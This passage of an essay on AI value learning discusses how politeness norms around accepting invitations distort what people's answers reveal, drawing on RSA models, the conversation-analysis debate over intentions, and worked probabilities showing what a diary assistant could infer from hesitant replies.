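Critics can make the same complaint about rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour, there is a reward function that fits it, so the claim that speakers maximise a reward does not, on its own, rule out any behaviour.

The claim that conversational norms can be written as rewards has empirical content when the modeller restricts the reward before looking at the data, as in the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. Suppose a guest gets some invitations face to face and others through an anonymous poll, where nobody can tell who declined. The modeller assumes in advance that an evening is worth the same however the invitation arrives, that refusing face to face carries a fixed penalty, and that refusing anonymously carries none. If the guest accepts 27% of anonymous invitations to dinner and 88% of those made in person, then with β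 = 1 dinner is worth −1 and the penalty for refusing in person is 3.

So far the model has fitted two observations with two parameters, so the fit doesn't show that the model is right. But suppose the guest accepts only 5% of anonymous invitations to karaoke. Karaoke must then be worth about −3, and the model predicts that the guest will accept half of the karaoke invitations made in person. If the guest accepts nearly all of them, the model is wrong, and a limit on the options seems a better description. This test works only if the cost stays the same across occasions, because a modeller who could choose a new cost for each one could fit any result.

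Pattern completion can be made testable in the same way. Researchers would fix the network, the description of the guest and the guest's memories in advance, then compare the network's predictions with what the guest says. The theory already includes one such conjecture, that newcomers to a group will learn and adopt its norms by watching what others approve and disapprove of. Researchers could then compare the two theories by how well they predict new cases, which is a better test than counting their mechanisms.

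### The dispute over intentions

Many conversation analysts would object to a more basic assumption, that understanding people means working out what they intended. The assumption goes back to Grice, who proposed in 1957 that speakers mean something when they intend their words to affect a hearer through the hearer's recognition of that intention. Stephen Levinson, a modern defender quoted in Haugh's *Intention in pragmatics* (2008), holds that people in conversation must infer the likely goals behind one another's behaviour, which is close to a description of inverse reinforcement learning.

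Haugh attributes the opposing view to several conversation analysts and psychologists, including Heritage in *Intention, meaning and strategy* (1990). On this view, people mostly construct intentions afterwards, when they have to account for what they did. A guest who sounded cold on the phone may say the next day, "I didn't mean it like that." The guest says this to repair a friendship, and it may not describe anything that was in their mind during the call.

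Arundale (2008), in *Against (Gricean) intentions at the heart of human interaction*, argues that Grice's followers kept the picture behind an older theory they rejected. In that theory, the speaker packs a meaning into words and the hearer unpacks it. In his view, Grice's followers replaced the packed meaning with an intention. He argues that each turn can change what earlier turns mean, so speakers and hearers settle meanings together. He thinks the core of conversation is people attributing meanings to one another and holding one another accountable for them.

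An exchange that Heritage reproduces shows why this is attractive. A nurse visiting a new baby sees him chewing on something and remarks to the parents that he's enjoying it. The father agrees. The mother says that he isn't hungry, because he has just had his bottle. The father treats the remark as small talk, while the mother treats it as possible criticism. The recording shows both interpretations but not what the nurse intended, which may have been nothing in particular.

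Wedgwood (2011) gave the Gricean answer in *The individual in interaction*. He argued that the critics attack too narrow an idea of intention, and that every theory of communication needs some version of it. People don't produce utterances at random, and to say that someone has been misunderstood is to say that the hearer missed what they intended. He added that the critics rely on intentions in their own accounts without admitting it. There is some support for this in a classic passage, quoted by Heritage, where Schegloff and Sacks explain that a reply lets the first speaker see that "what he intended was indeed understood".

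Haugh (2012), in *On understandings of intention*, replied that Wedgwood had defended intentions by making them too vague to test. If an intention can be unconscious, and the hearer can recognise it unconsciously, nobody could show that it was absent. This is the same charge of emptiness, applied to intentions. Haugh also argued that we hold people accountable for what they say because we presume they control it, which doesn't require us to identify a particular intention behind each remark. But he accepted that speakers sometimes have goals and that hearers sometimes infer them.

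One of his examples, from Levinson, shows what a value learner could take from each side. Someone asks a friend whether he is going to a talk by Popper. The friend says he can't make it, then guesses, "You wanted me to record it didn't you". The first speaker laughs and says "yeah". The friend seems to have inferred a want that the question never mentioned, as Grice would expect. But he had to know how people lead up to requests to recognise that the question was leading up to one. The "yeah" that confirms his guess is also a reply to a question designed to get a yes.

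A value learner does not need to settle most of this dispute, because a pause can be good evidence of reluctance even if the guest was trying to hide it. Schegloff's *Reflections on talk and social structure* likewise separates what drives people to act, such as interest or utility, from the interaction in which they act. Still, Arundale's emphasis on accountability matters in practice, because once the guest has said "yeah, sure", the host is entitled to expect them on Saturday, whatever the guest wanted. A diary assistant should therefore record what the guest has agreed to separately from what the guest would like.

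### The invitation in numbers

With some invented figures, we can calculate how much a norm hides. Half of all guests want to go out on Saturday. Of those who want to, 90% say yes, and the rest have another engagement. Without any norm, 10% of those who don't want to go say yes anyway. A yes then raises the chance that the guest wants to go from 50% to 90%:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

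Now suppose that a norm of accepting invitations raises the share of unwilling guests who say yes from 10% to 60%. The same yes now gives only 60%:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The host can also hear how the guest says yes. Suppose that 10% of willing guests who accept pause first, and that 50% of unwilling guests who accept do so. After a pause and a yes, the chance that the guest wants to go is:

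0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.23

| Reply, with the norm in force | Chance that the guest wants to go |
|---|---|
| Prompt yes | 73% |
| Yes after a pause | 23% |
| No | 20% |

In this example, a hesitant yes is almost as strong a sign of reluctance as a no. A learner given only a transcript without pauses would put both a hesitant yes and an immediate yes at 60%.

A learner that always chose the more likely answer would be right for about 90% of guests without the norm. With the norm, it would be right for about 65% if it had only the words to go on, and about 76% if it could also hear the pauses. The pauses therefore recover a little under half of the accuracy lost to the norm.

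The size of this recovery depends on how often willing and unwilling people pause before accepting, which nobody has measured. Kendrick and Torreira timed acceptances without knowing which callers were willing. If only 20% of unwilling acceptors paused, the chance that someone who gave a hesitant yes was willing would be 43% instead of 23%.

None of these calculations depends on why unwilling guests say yes 60% of the time. All four accounts of norms can supply that figure:

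| Account | Why 60% of unwilling guests accept | What would change the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 56% feel unable to refuse, and a tenth of the others accept anyway | An explicit way out, such as "no worries if you're busy" |
| Cost | Refusing has a cost of 2.6, with β = 1 | A worse evening, or an easier way to refuse |
| Equilibrium | Hosts suspect guests who refuse, because few friendly guests do | Enough people starting to refuse |
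| Pattern completion | That is what such guests usually do | New precedents, or a guest who sees the situation differently |

A learner that only ever hears this host invite these guests could use any of the four accounts. The differences matter when the learner has to predict what the guests will say elsewhere, such as in a private message or in another town. The limit and cost accounts imply that a guest will be franker wherever refusing is easy. On the pattern-completion account, whether a guest is franker in a private message depends on what similar people usually do in private messages.

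### Asking instead of reasoning

Inferring what someone wants from their pauses and wording takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 possible states and 1,000 possible utterances, the pragmatic listener in the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model must consider a million combinations to interpret one utterance. A literal listener only has to check which of the 1,000 states fit the utterance, and can ask a question if several do.

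*A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning* (Van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues, 2020) compared two strategies for dealing with ambiguity: speakers and listeners reasoning about each other, and listeners starting a repair. The researchers used simulations and a mathematical analysis of how much computation each strategy requires, and scored the strategies on successful communication, computation and length of conversation. Agents with a simple form of repair needed less computation than those that reasoned about each other, but had longer conversations. Their efficiency depended heavily on the details of the repair mechanism.

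A related talk, *Incorporating Interaction in Models of Language Use*, describes this as outsourcing part of the reasoning to the interaction. This is a good reason to doubt that people carry out all the calculations in a pragmatic model. But repair doesn't make reasoning unnecessary. In simulations from another study, *The treachery of words*, pragmatic reasoning already accounted for much of the success in identifying what a speaker was referring to, and asking for clarification could help only under certain conditions.

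Asking is also better at clarifying what someone's words mean than what they want. Suppose the host hears the guest's yes and asks, "Are you sure?" All the willing guests say they are. If the norm still has most of its force, perhaps 80% of the unwilling guests who accepted say so too, and the host's estimate that the guest wants to go rises only from 60% to 65%. If the guest's own diary assistant asks in private instead, and only 10% of those unwilling guests still say they want to go, a second yes raises the estimate to 94%. The private question helps mainly because the guest doesn't mind disappointing the assistant.

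### Noise to remove or something people value

If the learner only needs to decide whether the guest wants to go out on Saturday, treating the norm as noise is the right approach. The learner would estimate how far politeness distorts the guest's answers, subtract that distortion, and act on what remains.

The assistant goes wrong if it then acts as though the norm didn't matter. Suppose it concludes that the guest would rather stay in, and replies to the host with just "No." The guest wanted to avoid the evening but also to keep the friend, and would have thanked the host and softened the refusal. The norm obscured the guest's wish about Saturday, but it was also part of what the guest cared about.

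In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the main target for AI systems. They argue that an assistant should instead meet the normative standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A 2024 paper by Leibo and colleagues has a similar aim. They argue that societies hold together despite deep disagreements about goals because people share a sense of what is appropriate and ways of settling conflicts. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones. Safety researchers once worried about how to write that distinction into a reward function, but a language model can already predict which item somebody will want back.

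An assistant can use standards of this kind to decide how to decline an invitation, but not whether to decline it. If it relied only on what people like the guest usually do, it would accept on the guest's behalf, because they usually accept. It would then repeat the behaviour that the guest might have hoped to escape by using an assistant.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, treat conversational norms as a target in their own right, separate from ethical ones. They list eleven things a well-aligned conversational system should do, such as keep track of what it and the user both take for granted, point out misunderstandings, let users check and correct its understanding, and keep different audiences apart. To illustrate the last, they recall the civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael, who spoke differently to Black and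 white audiences until radio and television put both in front of him at once. A diary assistant also has two audiences, and a guest who tells it "I can't face another of his dinners" doesn't expect it to tell the host.

People can follow a norm without valuing it. In the town where guests make excuses, each friendly refusal loses the guest one point in effort. In the town where they refuse flatly, the expected loss is only half a point. Guests in the first town might all welcome the other custom, but anyone who tried it alone would seem hostile. (Their hosts might object, since they would lose a way to tell who dislikes them.) A learner that saw these guests make excuses could easily conclude that they value making excuses. To avoid this mistake, it would need evidence of whether they would keep the custom if everyone could drop it together.

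Pattern completion makes subtracting norms harder. On that theory, someone who thinks "I'm the kind of person who likes rock music" is completing a pattern from their experiences and the groups they belong to, rather than reading off a stored utility. If preferences form this way, a learner that removed every social influence might find no preference left. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* adds that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward, so it can't explain someone who moves from rock to electronic music. That is a fair objection to the simplest methods, but not to systems like the one by Ma and colleagues, which let a user's goals change during a conversation.

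The diary assistant needs to know which social influences the guest would stand by, rather than find a preference that society never shaped. The guest may be glad to be someone who turns up for friends and still resent having to invent reasons for staying in. Sterken and Kirkpatrick say that honesty shouldn't disproportionately hinder successful communication, but declining a dinner seldom requires a lie. The assistant can thank the host and say that the guest won't be joining them this time, without giving an excuse.
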